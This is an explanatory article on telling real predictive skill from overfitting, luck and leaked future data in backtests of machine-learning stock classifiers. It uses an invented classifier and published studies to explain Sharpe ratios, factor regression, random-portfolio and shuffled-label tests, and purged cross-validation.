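# Do backtested machine-learning stock classifiers show predictive skill or overfitting?

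## How a stock classifier is built and backtested

A stock classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts stocks into classes, usually those likely to beat a market index over a future period and those likely not to. Its builder usually judges it with a backtest, which simulates how a strategy based on the model would have performed on historical data. Backtests can show very high returns. In *When Price Charts Rhyme*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an image model to match each US stock's recent price chart with similar charts from the past. A simulated portfolio that bought the stocks with the best-looking matches and sold short those with the worst earned 85% a year over 2001–2025, before trading costs.

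A backtest result is harder to interpret than to produce. Suppose a model's picks beat the index by four percentage points a year in a five-year historical test. A reader has to decide whether the model can forecast, and so whether it would keep beating the index with real money. Nobody traded on the model during those five years. In *Machine Learning for Asset Managers*, the quantitative finance researcher Marcos López de Prado describes a backtest as a "simulation of a past that never happened".

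### An invented classifier

A made-up example shows where the four points come from. It uses an index of 500 large companies and fifteen years of history. At the end of every quarter, the builder writes one row for each company then in the index. Each row holds forty features, which are facts an investor could have looked up that day, such as the change in the share price over the past twelve months or the company's profit as a share of its market value.

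A backtest should give the classifier only data that was available on the prediction date. Companies publish their accounts weeks after a quarter ends, so Wolff and Echterling (2023) lagged all accounting data by three months when they built a classifier for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, in *Stock picking with machine learning*.

Each row also gets a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. Here the label is 1 if the stock beat the index over the following three months and 0 if it did not. Three rows from one date, with two of the forty features, might look like this:

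| Stock | Price change, past 12 months | Profit ÷ market value | Stock's return, next 3 months | Index return, next 3 months | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +18% | 7% | +5% | +2% | 1 |
| B | −6% | 9% | +1% | +2% | 0 |
| C | +31% | 2% | −4% | +2% | 0 |

Stock B made money but still gets a 0, because the label records only whether it beat the index. For simplicity, we assume that half of all rows are labeled 1, so blind guessing is right half the time. Wolff and Echterling get this balance by labeling a stock 1 when it beats the median stock over the next week.

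The training data cover 500 stocks over the 40 quarters of years 1 to 10, which gives 20,000 rows. The builder fits a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s). Training finds the weights whose probabilities best match the labels. Suppose the price change gets a weight of 0.05 and the profit measure a weight of 0.04, with both features measured in standard deviations from the average. A stock that is one standard deviation above average on price change, 1.5 above on profit, and average on everything else scores 0.11, which converts to a 52.7% chance of beating the index. Sensible stock classifiers produce many probabilities of about that size.

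Years 11 to 15 are the test period. At the start of each of the 20 quarters, the model assigns all 500 stocks a probability, and the simulated portfolio buys equal amounts of the 50 with the highest probabilities and holds them for three months. The model's weights stay fixed after year 10, so the test is out-of-sample, meaning it uses data that played no part in building the model. Many studies instead retrain during the test period. Wolff and Echterling, for example, run a walk-forward test, refitting their models every January on the previous three years of data and applying them to the next year.

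### Measuring the result

In the test years, the picks returned an average of 3.0% a quarter and the index 2.0%, so the return above the index was 1.0 percentage point a quarter, or about 4 points a year. The index may not be the right benchmark. Of the 1,000 individual picks (50 in each of 20 quarters), 520 beat the index.

An average return doesn't show how much returns varied, so the usual measure is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns, both annualized. If cash earned 0.5% a quarter, the picks earned 2.5% a quarter above it, or 10% a year. Suppose their returns had a standard deviation of 9% a quarter. Average returns grow in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so the annual standard deviation is double, or 18%. The picks' Sharpe ratio is 10/18, or 0.56. The index,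 which returned 6% a year above cash with an annual standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.38.

Wolff and Echterling report a Sharpe ratio of 0.40 for the S&P 500 between 2002 and early 2021, and 0.84 for their best 50-stock portfolio. They seem to divide the return by its standard deviation without first subtracting the cash rate, which would slightly raise all their ratios. The chart-matching portfolio of Chen and colleagues had a ratio of 6.37 with equal amounts in every stock, and 2.38 with larger companies weighted more heavily up to a cap. According to *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026), a statistical paper, a strategy's true ratio is unlikely to be much above 2.5. A backtest far above that calls for a closer check of what the portfolio holds and whether anyone could have traded it at the assumed prices.

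The Sharpe ratio turns into a measure of evidence once the length of the record comes in. The t-statistic divides an average by the uncertainty of that average, which is the standard deviation over the square root of the number of observations. As Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, set out, the Sharpe ratio is therefore the t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of periods. With yearly figures:

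t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

For the invented picks, the t-statistic is 0.56 × √5, or about 1.2. But this only tests whether the picks earned more than cash, which almost any basket of stocks should do in the long run. The model is supposed to beat the index, so the calculation has to use returns above the index instead of returns above cash. The picks beat the index by an average of 4% a year. If that margin had a standard deviation of 4% a quarter, or 8% a year, the ratio of margin to standard deviation is 0.5 and the t-statistic is 0.5 × √5, or about 1.1.

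A t-statistic is used to test a result against the null hypothesis, the assumption that the model has no skill. In the example, this means that the true average margin over the index is zero and the observed 1.0% a quarter came from chance. If that were true, about one five-year test in seven would still produce a t-statistic of 1.1 or higher. By the usual convention, a result needs a t-statistic of about 2, which corresponds to a 5% chance of a result that extreme in either direction. In a stronger case from Harvey and Liu, a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 sustained over twenty years of monthly returns would arise by chance with a probability of only 0.0008, provided that no other strategy was tested. Their calculation also assumes independent, normally distributed returns, and real returns have more extreme moves than a normal distribution would produce.

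The invented backtest is equally weak evidence for and against skill. Published work sometimes draws stronger conclusions from similar evidence. *Machine Learning for Stock Prediction Based on Fundamental Analysis* (2022) trained three models on the accounts of 70 companies and reported a portfolio that beat the whole group by a compounded 33.5% over 18 quarters. The paper drew "a safe conclusion" from results like this that the models can pick near-term winners and losers. Eighteen quarterly differences are weak support for calling that conclusion safe, even when the total is large.

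Measuring overfitting also requires results from the training years. Suppose the model's 50 highest-ranked stocks beat the index 58% of the time in the training years, 1 to 10, and 52% in the test years, 11 to 15. Most of that six-point gap is probably overfitting, because training fits the model's weights both to lasting patterns and to accidents of those ten years that do not recur. A model with many thousands of weights could get 90% of its training labels right and then do no better than chance on later data. If the builder tries many models and keeps the one with the best backtest, the choice itself fits accidents of the test years, which researchers call backtest overfitting.

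### Why returns are harder to predict than images

A stock's features contain very little of the information that determines its next return. The course notes *Machine Learning for Return Prediction* put a typical stock's monthly volatility at roughly 10% and the part a model might predict at 0.1% to 0.5%. By contrast, in object recognition, one of the tasks that made machine learning well known, a photograph contains nearly everything needed to label it.

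If a stock's expected margin over the index is 0.5% and the noise around it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, the stock beats the index 52.0% of the time. With a margin of 0.1%, the figure is 50.4%. The accuracies that Wolff and Echterling measured on weekly data, 50.4% to 50.8% across all their models, fall in this range. Such accuracies would be very poor in image recognition, but they may be close to the best achievable in predicting stocks.

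A small edge can still make money because a portfolio holds many stocks and much of the noise averages out. With 50 stocks whose errors were independent, a noise of 10% would shrink to 1.4% while the edge stayed the same. Stocks tend to move together, so the real reduction is smaller. Choosing only the stocks with the most extreme predictions also helps. Wolff and Echterling's combined model was right 52.6% of the time for the tenth of stocks with the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. The 50 stocks it ranked highest returned 20.8% a year before costs, compared with 6.6% for the S&P 500 and 11.1% for an equal-weighted portfolio of all the index's members.

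A small edge is hard to tell from none. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026), language models given simple prompts classified stocks with an average accuracy of 55.4%, but ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 34% to 71% over a ten-month live sample. A single good stretch would have been a very poor guide to the whole sample.

More data would settle the matter, but researchers cannot produce more market history on demand. Kelly and Xiu (2023), in *Financial Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, note that many standard data sets in macro finance have only a few hundred monthly observations, and that new ones arrive only as time passes. Nobody can rerun the 2008 crisis with slight changes to test a model. Even the invented classifier's 20,000 training rows contain less independent information than their number suggests, since all 500 stocks in a quarter share the same economic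 news and there are only 40 quarters. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) adds that estimating expected returns often takes decades of data, and a signal may decay before the estimate becomes precise enough to be useful.

Signals decay partly because people trade on them. If a model predicts that certain stocks will rise next week, its users buy them today, which raises today's price and shrinks next week's rise. Krauss, Do and Huck (2016), in *Deep neural networks, gradient-boosted trees, random forests*, ran daily classifiers on the S&P 500 from 1992 to 2015 and found returns above 0.45% a day before costs, with profits declining in the later years. In a press release carried by the German science news service idw, the researchers suggested that the growing use of artificial intelligence in trading may have caused the decline. That is a guess, but it fits evidence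 that predictable returns are larger among stocks that are harder to trade against. In the results of Chen and colleagues, the best-ranked stocks outperformed the worst-ranked by 14% a year among the stocks easiest to trade against and by 119% among the hardest.

Returns may be more predictable than a model's measured fit suggests. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the gap between the fit a model achieves on a finite sample and the fit it would achieve with unlimited data, and concludes that predictability often looks weak only because the data are limited. If so, a classifier with 51% accuracy may be picking up a fraction of a larger pattern. But an investor can use only that fraction, so the argument bears more on whether skill is possible than on whether a particular backtest shows it.

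### Skill, luck and information from the future

Three things can produce a four-point margin in a backtest, and they can all be at work in the same one.

The model may have skill, meaning that its choice of stocks gives it an expected gain over a fair benchmark on unseen data. Researchers can check this by running the model on data that had no influence on its design, for long enough to get the t-statistic well away from zero, and subtracting what the portfolio would have earned anyway from its exposure to the market and other known risks. If a gain remains, skill becomes the most likely explanation, as long as the other two explanations fail.

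Once a builder has searched through many strategies, luck becomes a serious alternative explanation for a good backtest. Harvey (2015), in *Lucky Factors Presentation*, shows a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1, a t-statistic of 2.91 and consistent gains, and compares it with 200 series of random returns whose true average is zero. After a correction for multiple testing, no strategy in the example is significant. Combining predictors makes the problem worse. Novy-Marx (2015), in *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, found that combinations of randomly generated signals easily produce "highly significant" backtests, because the researcher points each signal in whichever direction worked in the past. Training does much the same to the invented classifier's forty features when it sets the signs of their weights, so the classifier's training record is weak evidence of skill.

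Tests for luck adjust a backtest's result for the number of strategies tried. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells a backtesting platform, matches several such tests to the failures they detect. The deflated Sharpe ratio checks whether the winning result is unusual given how many candidates competed. The probability of backtest overfitting measures how often the best in-sample candidate falls below the median of its rivals out-of-sample. A test of superior predictive ability compares the strategy with its benchmark while allowing for repeated comparisons, and the minimum track record length checks whether the record is long enough. The company combined these tests with a check on whether the gains came from a single type of market. In simulated markets, the resulting score separated real edges from lucky ones almost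 perfectly, but on unseen real data, where few strategies had any edge left, it had no significant relation to later performance.

Leaked future information is a different problem because it improves the results on all of those tests. Suppose the builder of the invented classifier overlooks the reporting delay in company accounts and gives the model first-quarter profits on the last day of March. The model then buys companies whose good results investors won't see until April, and the backtest shows a large, steady margin with a high t-statistic. The checks that Santoni and colleagues combine all use the strategy's simulated returns, so they would miss a leak that raises those returns evenly. Finding the leak requires either checking when investors could first have seen each input or testing the model on prices from after it was finished.

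## What counts as beating an index by skill

The hypothetical classifier's picks beat their index by four percentage points a year, but the way a portfolio divides its money can produce such a lead without any forecasting. Most well-known indices, including the S&P 500, use capitalization weighting, which sets each company's share of the index in proportion to its market value (the share price times the number of shares). The classifier's portfolio uses equal weighting, which puts the same amount into each of its 50 stocks.

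Suppose an index holds five companies worth $100 billion, $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion and $10 billion. With capitalization weighting, the largest makes up half of the index and the smallest a twentieth. With equal weighting, each makes up a fifth. If the largest company returns 2% in a quarter and the other four return 6%, the index returns 4.0% and the equal-weighted portfolio 5.2%. The 1.2-point lead comes from the weighting and involves no forecast. In a quarter when the largest company does best, the equal-weighted portfolio trails the index for the same reason.

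In Wolff and Echterling's published backtest, the 50 top-ranked stocks beat the S&P 500 by 14.2 percentage points a year. Equal weighting alone accounts for 4.5 of those points, so at most 9.7 can come from the model's choice of stocks.

### Indices drawn at random

Clare, Motson and Thomas (2013), in *An evaluation of alternative equity indices*, measured how well randomly weighted stock indices would have performed from 1969 to 2011. For each year, they took the 1,000 largest US stocks with five years of past returns and made 1,000 random draws with replacement, adding 0.1% to a stock's weight each time it was drawn. They built ten million indices this way. $100 invested in the capitalization-weighted index of the same stocks grew to just under $5,000. Half of the random indices turned $100 into more than $8,700, and nearly all of them beat the capitalization-weighted index.

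The random indices did well because they were close to equal-weighted. Each stock had the same chance of being picked in every draw, so its average weight was 0.1%, whatever the size of the company. The equal-weighted index returned 11.0% a year and the capitalization-weighted one 9.4%. Clare and colleagues estimate that the tilt toward smaller companies added 1.3 percentage points a year to the equal-weighted index's relative return, and that no other exposure they measured added or subtracted as much as half a point.

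The ten million indices all share one tilt and one 43-year history, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The equal-weighted index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.39 against 0.32 for the capitalization-weighted one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tilt also failed for years at a time. In the 1990s the capitalization-weighted index returned 17.6% a year and the equal-weighted one 15.0%, and in some three-year periods the capitalization-weighted index beat every random index. In the 2000s the capitalization-weighted index returned 0.4% a year and the equal-weighted one 6.2%. A classifier with no skill, tested on equal-weighted picks from that decade, could have beaten the capitalization-weighted index by almost six percentage points a year. Cass Business School's *Was 2016 really the year of the monkey?* describes a later experiment in which 88% of a billion random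 indices of 500 US stocks beat the capitalization-weighted index in 2016.

### Most stocks lag the market

Random choice looks much worse in a study of individual stocks. Bessembinder (2018), in *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury bills?*, followed all 25,967 common stocks in the main database of US share prices from July 1926 to December 2016. Only 42.6% of them returned more, with dividends reinvested, than one-month Treasury bills (short-term government debt) did over the months the stock was listed. The median lifetime return was −2.3%, while the mean was above 18,000%.

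Mean and median can lie so far apart because a stock can lose at most 100% but has no limit on its gains, and because compounding stretches the difference. Bessembinder gives the example of a stock that rises or falls by 20% in each period with equal probability. After two periods it is up 44% a quarter of the time, down 4% half of the time and down 36% a quarter of the time. The average return is zero, yet three outcomes in four are losses. In the real data a small number of very large winners pull the market's return above what most stocks earn, and the share of stocks that beat the capitalization-weighted market falls as the holding period grows:

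| Holding period | All stocks that beat the market | Largest tenth of companies |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 46.3% | 48.9% |
| One year | 44.4% | 46.7% |
| One decade | 37.3% | 44.7% |
| Listed lifetime | 30.8% | not reported |

Bessembinder (2026), in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, extended the data to 2025 and found a median lifetime stock return of −6.9%. Hedge Fund Alpha, an investment news site, reports that 27.6% of stocks in the extended data kept pace with the market.

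Random portfolios also lagged in the 2018 study. Bessembinder drew 25 stocks at random each month, weighted them by market value, and repeated the exercise 20,000 times. These portfolios beat the market in 48.7% of years and 45.4% of decades, before costs. Clare and colleagues got the opposite result mainly because their random indices gave small companies as much weight as large ones, and partly because each held hundreds of stocks, enough to include many of the big winners. What counts as "better than chance" therefore depends on the weighting, the number of stocks held and the years of the test.

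### Accuracy and the base rate

The same figures show that accuracy can be a misleading measure of skill. In the invented training data, half of all stocks beat the index, but in the table above the share over one month or one year is closer to 45%. If 45% of stocks beat the index, a classifier that answers "no" for every stock is right 55% of the time, even though it has no skill and never identifies a stock to buy.

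Each "yes" changes that score in a simple way. A correct "yes" adds one right answer compared with always saying "no", and a wrong "yes" takes one away. Accuracy therefore rises above 55% only if more than half of the "yes" answers are correct, although a hit rate of 48% would already be better than chance. Suppose two classifiers each examine 1,000 stocks, of which 450 go on to beat the index, and each says "yes" to 100 of them:

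| Classifier | Correct "yes" answers | Accuracy | Average lead of correct picks | Average shortfall of wrong picks | Picks' return relative to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | none given | 55.0% | – | – | – |
| A | 48 of 100 | 54.6% | 6 points | 4 points | +0.8 points |
| B | 60 of 100 | 57.0% | 2 points | 4 points | −0.4 points |

Classifier B is more accurate than Classifier A but trails the index. Classifier A beats the index because its winners gain more than its losers lose, even though it is less accurate than always predicting "no". Labels of 1 and 0 leave out the size of each gain and loss, which matters a great deal in a market where a few stocks produce most of the return.

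Showalter and Gropp (2019), in *Validating Weak-form Market Efficiency in United States Stock Markets*, also say that accuracy reveals little about how well a system trades. They ran five machine-learning algorithms on daily US price data and tracked both the predictions and the resulting portfolios. After accounting for trading costs and risk, none of the systems beat the market consistently.

A hit rate should be compared with a base rate from the same dates and the same list of stocks. Of the invented classifier's 1,000 picks, 520 beat the index, a hit rate of 52%. If 45% of the index's members beat it over those 20 quarters, the picks were seven points better than chance. If the largest companies did poorly and 54% of members beat the index, the picks were two points worse than chance. Wolff and Echterling's median-based labels avoid this problem because about half of the stocks beat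 the median in any period, but a stock can beat the median and still trail the index.

### Separating alpha from known exposures

Equal weighting is one of several ways to earn a return without forecasting individual companies. Researchers have found that, over long periods, small companies have tended to beat large ones, companies priced low relative to their accounting value have tended to beat expensive ones, and stocks that rose over the past year have tended to keep beating those that fell. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French proposed size and cheapness as systematic sources of return in 1993, and Mark Carhart added recent price rises, known as momentum, in 1997. Investors can favor all three kinds of stock by following simple rules. A classifier that has only rediscovered these patterns has learned something true, but it has no skill beyond those rules.

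A factor regression measures how much of a portfolio's return such tilts explain. Each factor is itself a portfolio return, such as the return of small companies minus the return of large ones in the same month. The researcher fits this equation to the monthly record:

portfolio − cash = α + b × (market − cash) + s × (small − large) + v × (cheap − expensive) + m × (risers − fallers) + noise

The coefficients *b*, *s*, *v* and *m* are the portfolio's exposures. The intercept α, called alpha, is the average return left after subtracting what those exposures would have earned.

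The invented classifier is an obvious candidate for this treatment, since it gives positive weights to past price changes and to profit relative to market value. It will tend to buy rising and cheap stocks. Its picks earned 10% a year above cash, and the regression might divide that return as follows:

| Source of return | Exposure | Factor's return per year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market above cash | 1.0 | 6% | 6.0 points |
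| Small minus large | 0.5 | 2% | 1.0 points |
| Cheap minus expensive | 0.3 | 3% | 0.9 points |
| Risers minus fallers | 0.3 | 4% | 1.2 points |
| Alpha | – | – | 0.9 points |

The three tilts account for 3.1 points of the four-point lead over the index, leaving an alpha of 0.9 points a year. If the unexplained part of the return has a standard deviation of 4% a year, the t-statistic of the alpha is 0.9/4 × √5, or about 0.5, which is no evidence of skill but doesn't rule it out.

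An alpha depends on which factors the regression includes. When Clare and colleagues used the market as the only factor, their equal-weighted index showed an alpha of 0.09% a month, or about 1.1% a year, without making any forecasts. The regression also assumes constant exposures. A classifier that holds cheap stocks in some years and fast-rising ones in others may have average exposures near zero, and the gains from switching then appear as alpha. Those gains may reflect a real ability to time the factors, or two or three lucky switches. A researcher can check whether the alpha came from switching by recomputing the exposures at each date from the stocks the portfolio held.

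### Random portfolios

Factor regression needs a list of factors. Another approach is to build many portfolios that match the model's in everything except the choice of stocks, and count how many perform as well.

For the invented classifier, the researcher randomly draws 50 stocks from the 500 that were in the index at the start of each test quarter, puts equal amounts into each and holds them for three months. Linking the 20 quarters gives one random portfolio with a five-year record. The researcher repeats this 999 times and computes the average quarterly return of every record. The null hypothesis is that the model's choices are no better than random choices from the same list under the same rules.

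Suppose the random portfolios averaged 2.6% a quarter, compared with 2.0% for the index, because smaller members did well in those years. Suppose also that their five-year averages had a standard deviation of 0.45 points, about what 50 unrelated stocks would give if each had 15% of individual noise a quarter. The model's 3.0% is then 0.9 standard deviations above the random portfolios' average, and about 186 of the 999 random portfolios would do at least as well. Counting the model's own portfolio as another draw gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good under the null hypothesis, of 187/1,000, or 0.19. Measured from the index's 2.0% with the same spread, the model's result would have looked much stronger, at 2.2 standard deviations.

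Comparing a model's portfolio with random portfolios is a good test of skill only if the two are closely matched. *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (2024) found that most random portfolios of S&P 500 members beat the index. In a naive test, this would make the average investor look unskilled, although the result mostly reflects how the random portfolios are weighted. A loose match can also make a model look better than it is. If a classifier buys mainly fast-rising technology stocks and the random portfolios are spread across all industries, a good period for technology will look like skill. The test will also understate the role of luck, because 50 similar stocks rise and fall together far more than 50 unrelated ones.

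Researchers can match random portfolios to the model's more closely by drawing stocks from the same industry and size group as each of the model's picks. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) applies this idea to venture capital. It compares real portfolios with random ones that keep the timing, sector and location of the investments and change only the companies, and it finds little difference between them. But a model whose skill is picking the right industries would show no skill against random portfolios with the same industry weights, so researchers have to decide in advance which choices the model should get credit for.

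A stock list chosen with hindsight also inflates backtested returns. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2008) ran ten random strategies over 2001–2006 on 500 stocks from an index list chosen this way. They earned an average of 9.1% a year with a Sharpe ratio of about 2, far ahead of the S&P 500. A model tested on such a list gets the same advantage. Comparing the model with random portfolios from the same list removes much of that advantage from its measured outperformance, but its absolute return is still useless as a forecast.

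The length of the test also matters. Gui (2024), in *Machine learning in weekly movement prediction*, cites a review in which more than 87% of papers reported beating their benchmarks, which differed from paper to paper, and proposes random traders as a common benchmark for stock-movement classifiers. Gui's own test set has 20 weeks. A trader who tossed a coin each week would call at least 14 of 20 directions correctly about 6% of the time, so a score of 14 is weak evidence of skill even against a well-chosen random benchmark.

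### A published comparison with random portfolios

In *Maximally Machine-Learnable Portfolios*, Goulet Coulombe and Göbel (2022) used random portfolios to test MACE, a system that searches for the combination of stocks whose next return is easiest to predict and trades that combination as if it were a single stock. MACE forecasts returns rather than classifying stocks. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, forecasts the combination's daily return from its own past returns. A regression then adjusts the stock weights so that the combination follows the forecasts more closely, and the two steps alternate. In the daily application, Goulet Coulombe and Göbel trained MACE on the 20, 50 or 100 largest Nasdaq companies from 2000 to 2016 and tested it from 2017 to 2022.

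For the comparison, they drew 300 random combinations of the same stocks, half of them without short positions, and forecast each with a random forest, as they did for MACE, so only the way of choosing the combination differed. They measured out-of-sample R², which is positive when the forecasts have smaller squared errors than the historical average return. Outside the first wave of Covid-19 (February to April 2020), almost 95% of the random combinations scored below zero, while MACE scored 0.56% with 20 stocks and 0.86% with 100. During the first wave, MACE scored 7.86% and 12.20%, respectively. All four scores were above the 95th percentile of the random combinations.

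The search didn't use the test data, so this is good evidence that it found more predictable combinations than chance would have. But the evidence covers only two of the three portfolio sizes. The 50-stock version scored −1.07% outside the Covid months, practically the same as an equal-weighted portfolio of the same 50 stocks with the same forecaster. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel also compared only the accuracy of the forecasts with the random combinations, not the profits. The 100-stock version earned 41% a year in the test before trading costs, but the paper doesn't show how often a random combination traded by the same rules would have earned as much.

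### Shuffled labels

Random portfolios replace the model's picks. Label shuffling keeps the whole machinery of the model and removes the information it could have learned. For the invented classifier it works like this:

1. In every training quarter, the researcher takes the 500 labels and deals them out again at random among that quarter's 500 stocks. The features stay where they are.
2. The researcher builds the model again from the shuffled data, repeating every step that used labels the first time, including the choice of features and settings.
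3. The new model picks 50 stocks in each quarter of the real, unshuffled test years, and the researcher records its lead over the index.
4. After several hundred repetitions, the researcher counts how many shuffled-label models did as well as the real one.

The null hypothesis is that, on any given date, a stock's features carry no information about which label it will get. Models trained on shuffled labels still pick stocks based on their features, so one may by chance pick mostly cheap utilities and another mostly fast-growing software companies. Their portfolios therefore resemble the real model's more than a set of 50 unrelated stocks would.

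The shuffled models also show how much of a model's training performance is memorization. The real model's top picks beat the index 58% of the time in the training years. If models trained on shuffled labels reach 57% on those same labels, nearly all of the real model's training success could have come from fitting chance patterns.

Shuffling goes wrong most easily when the researcher mixes labels from different dates. This treats all 20,000 training labels as independent, although similar stocks tend to succeed or fail together in the same quarter. For example, the cheaper half of the stocks supplies 10,000 rows over 40 quarters. If the labels were independent and half of all labels were 1, the share of 1s in this group would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.02 between labels in the same quarter raises that to 1.2 points. A share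 of 51.5% would then be only 1.2 standard deviations above one half, but shuffling across dates would make it appear to be three. A model trained on the real labels can therefore find larger accidental patterns than models trained on the shuffled labels, and it looks skilled by comparison.

Shuffling labels within each quarter keeps the quarter's share of winners and so respects moves that affect the whole market, but it still separates two banks that rose and fell together. Shifting every company's labels by the same number of quarters preserves all the links between companies. With 40 training quarters, however, there are only 39 such shifts, so the p-value can't fall below 1 in 40. A company that does well for many years would also keep many of its good labels, which leaves some real information in the shifted data and makes the test too strict. Researchers can avoid some of these limits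 by simulating entire markets without predictability.

The label-shuffling test is also too lenient if the researcher tunes the model on the real labels and then only refits the final version on shuffled ones, because only the real model was tuned to its own labels. Retraining on the real labels with a new random seed is a different test, because it leaves any predictive information in the data.

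Even a careful shuffle can't distinguish skill from a known tilt. If cheap stocks did well in both the training and the test years, a classifier that learned to buy them will beat nearly all its shuffled versions. The researcher can correct for this by running the factor regression on the real portfolio and every shuffled one, then comparing their alphas instead of their leads over the index. The same correction works for random portfolios.

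## What makes a test out-of-sample, and how long it must run

Comparisons with random portfolios and shuffled labels measure skill only if the test years played no part in building the model. Training only on other years doesn't guarantee this. The invented classifier's weights come from years 1 to 10, but its builder also chose the forty features, how to scale them, the type of model and the number of stocks to hold. If results from years 11 to 15 influenced any of those choices, the test is partly in-sample.

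In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) considers a test out-of-sample only if every step from raw data to chosen model, including preprocessing, feature construction, tuning and model choice, uses in-sample data alone. Scaling is easy to overlook. If the builder scales the features with averages and standard deviations computed from all fifteen years, every training row carries a little information about the test period. The builder should compute them on the training years and apply the same numbers to the test years.

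Nikolopoulos shows that if the test data are kept completely separate from the data used to build the model, a model that won an in-sample search only by luck has no advantage in the test and behaves there like a single model chosen in advance. The advantage returns once the builder changes something after seeing the test result. To choose settings without using the test years, builders usually set aside part of the earlier data as validation data.

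### Ways of splitting the history

The invented backtest uses a single holdout block at the end of the history. This keeps the data in time order but covers only one stretch of the market. A walk-forward test, like the one Wolff and Echterling ran, covers more. It tests a series of models on successive blocks, training each model only on earlier data, and joins the results into one continuous record. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits Robert Pardo's work of 1992 and 2008 with pioneering the method, which it calls the industry standard for realistic trading simulation.

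With a rolling window, the training period keeps a fixed length and drops its oldest data at each step. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of what a quantum-computing layer adds to a stock-ranking model, trains on 500 trading days, chooses among models on the next 60, leaves out 20 and tests on 125. All of these periods then move forward by 125 days. The study's 1,161 days of history allow four such runs, for a total of 500 test days, or about two years. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), which tests a trading system meant to profit whichever way the market moves, uses 36 months for training, six for validation and six for testing. Its 22 test blocks cover every month from January 2014 to December 2024.

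An expanding window keeps the same starting date and adds each finished block to the training data, so later models train on more data. The builder of the invented classifier could train on years 1 to 5 and test on year 6, then train on years 1 to 6 and test on year 7, and so on for ten test years. A rolling window discards old data that may no longer resemble the present market. It also trains every model on the same amount of data, so changes in performance between blocks can't come from the size of the training set.

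Testing on more of the history leaves less of it for training. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that if all training data must come before the test data, the share of the history used for testing plus the share available to the least-trained model can't exceed one. If a walk-forward test covers the last ten of fifteen years and the model is retrained each year on all earlier data, the first model trains on five years and the average is 9.5. A model put into use today would train on all fifteen. Walk-forward tests therefore tend to understate the performance of models that improve with more data, and they favor simple models, which need less.

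Random cross-validation, the usual method in other areas of machine learning, can give a stock classifier information that no investor had on the prediction date. The method shuffles all the rows, splits them into (for example) five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and rotates until each group has been the test set once. It appears to avoid the trade-off because every row gets tested and every model trains on 80% of the data. The method works when rows are independent, as with photographs of unrelated objects, but stocks in the same quarter are not independent. Shuffling puts some of a quarter's oil companies in the training set and others in the test set, so the model can learn that oil companies did well that quarter and apply the lesson to the rest.

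Overlapping labels make the problem worse. Suppose the builder triples the number of rows by writing one for each company every month instead of every quarter, but keeps the three-month labels. A company's end-of-January row then has a label covering February to April, and its end-of-February row has one covering March to May. The two labels share two of their three months, so if monthly returns are independent, the returns behind them have a correlation of two thirds. The features barely change between the two rows, so a flexible model that has memorized one row's label can use it to predict much of the other's.

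Li measured the effect on data that contained nothing to predict. The experiment generated 3,000 periods of random returns, labeled each period with the total return over the next 20, and used four moving averages of past returns as features. The model predicted each label by copying the label of the most similar training row. The correlation between predictions and outcomes should have been zero:

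| Test method | Measured correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random five-fold cross-validation | +0.318 | 0.012 |
| Five unbroken blocks of time | +0.004 | 0.012 |
| Five blocks, with 20 periods removed on each side of the test block | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Expanding walk-forward, with a 20-period gap | +0.017 | 0.015 |
| Holdout of the last 20%, with a 20-period gap | +0.044 | 0.028 |

Random cross-validation made pure noise look like strong forecasting skill. The version with unbroken blocks trained on just as much data from after the test rows, but most of that data was far from them in time. In a related run, Li removed all training rows within a chosen distance of each test row. The false correlation was 0.340 with no gap, 0.134 with a gap of two periods, and 0.040 with a gap of six, and it was gone by fourteen. Copying the most similar row exploits this leak about as well as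 any method could. The invented classifier has weights for only forty features and can't memorize individual rows, so it would gain much less from the leak.

Cross-validation with unbroken blocks passed this test, but it still doesn't simulate trading. Real markets change, and a model that trains on years 12 to 15 and is tested on year 11 has already trained on the conditions it is tested under. Li argues that such a test can show that a type of model could have fitted the period, but not "could you have made that money at the time". Li recommends choosing settings with blocked cross-validation, with rows removed around each block, and confirming the result on a later period that wasn't used for any choice.

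### Purging and the embargo

Which rows must go depends on the labels. Take the monthly rows with three-month labels, and let the test block be the predictions made at the end of each month from January to June. The last of these has a label that runs to the end of September, so the test labels together cover February to September. In cross-validation, training rows come from both sides of the block:

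| Prediction made at the end of | Months covered by the label | Use |
|---|---|---|
| October | November–January | Training |
| November | December–February | Purged |
| December | January–March | Purged |
| January to June | February–September | Test |
| July | August–October | Purged |
| August | September–November | Purged |
| September | October–December | Embargoed |
| October | November–January | Training |

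Purging removes every training row whose label period overlaps a test row's. Here it removes two prediction dates before the block and two after it, for all 500 companies. Rows from the October before the block can stay, because their labels end on the day of the first test prediction.

The embargo is an extra gap after the block. The September row's label shares no month with the test labels, but it may reflect some of the same events. If good news about a company in September takes until October to reach the share price in full, the label for October to December partly reflects an event that also affected a test label. A one-month embargo removes that row. The block needs no matching gap before it, because a live trader would know about earlier events on the day of the first prediction.

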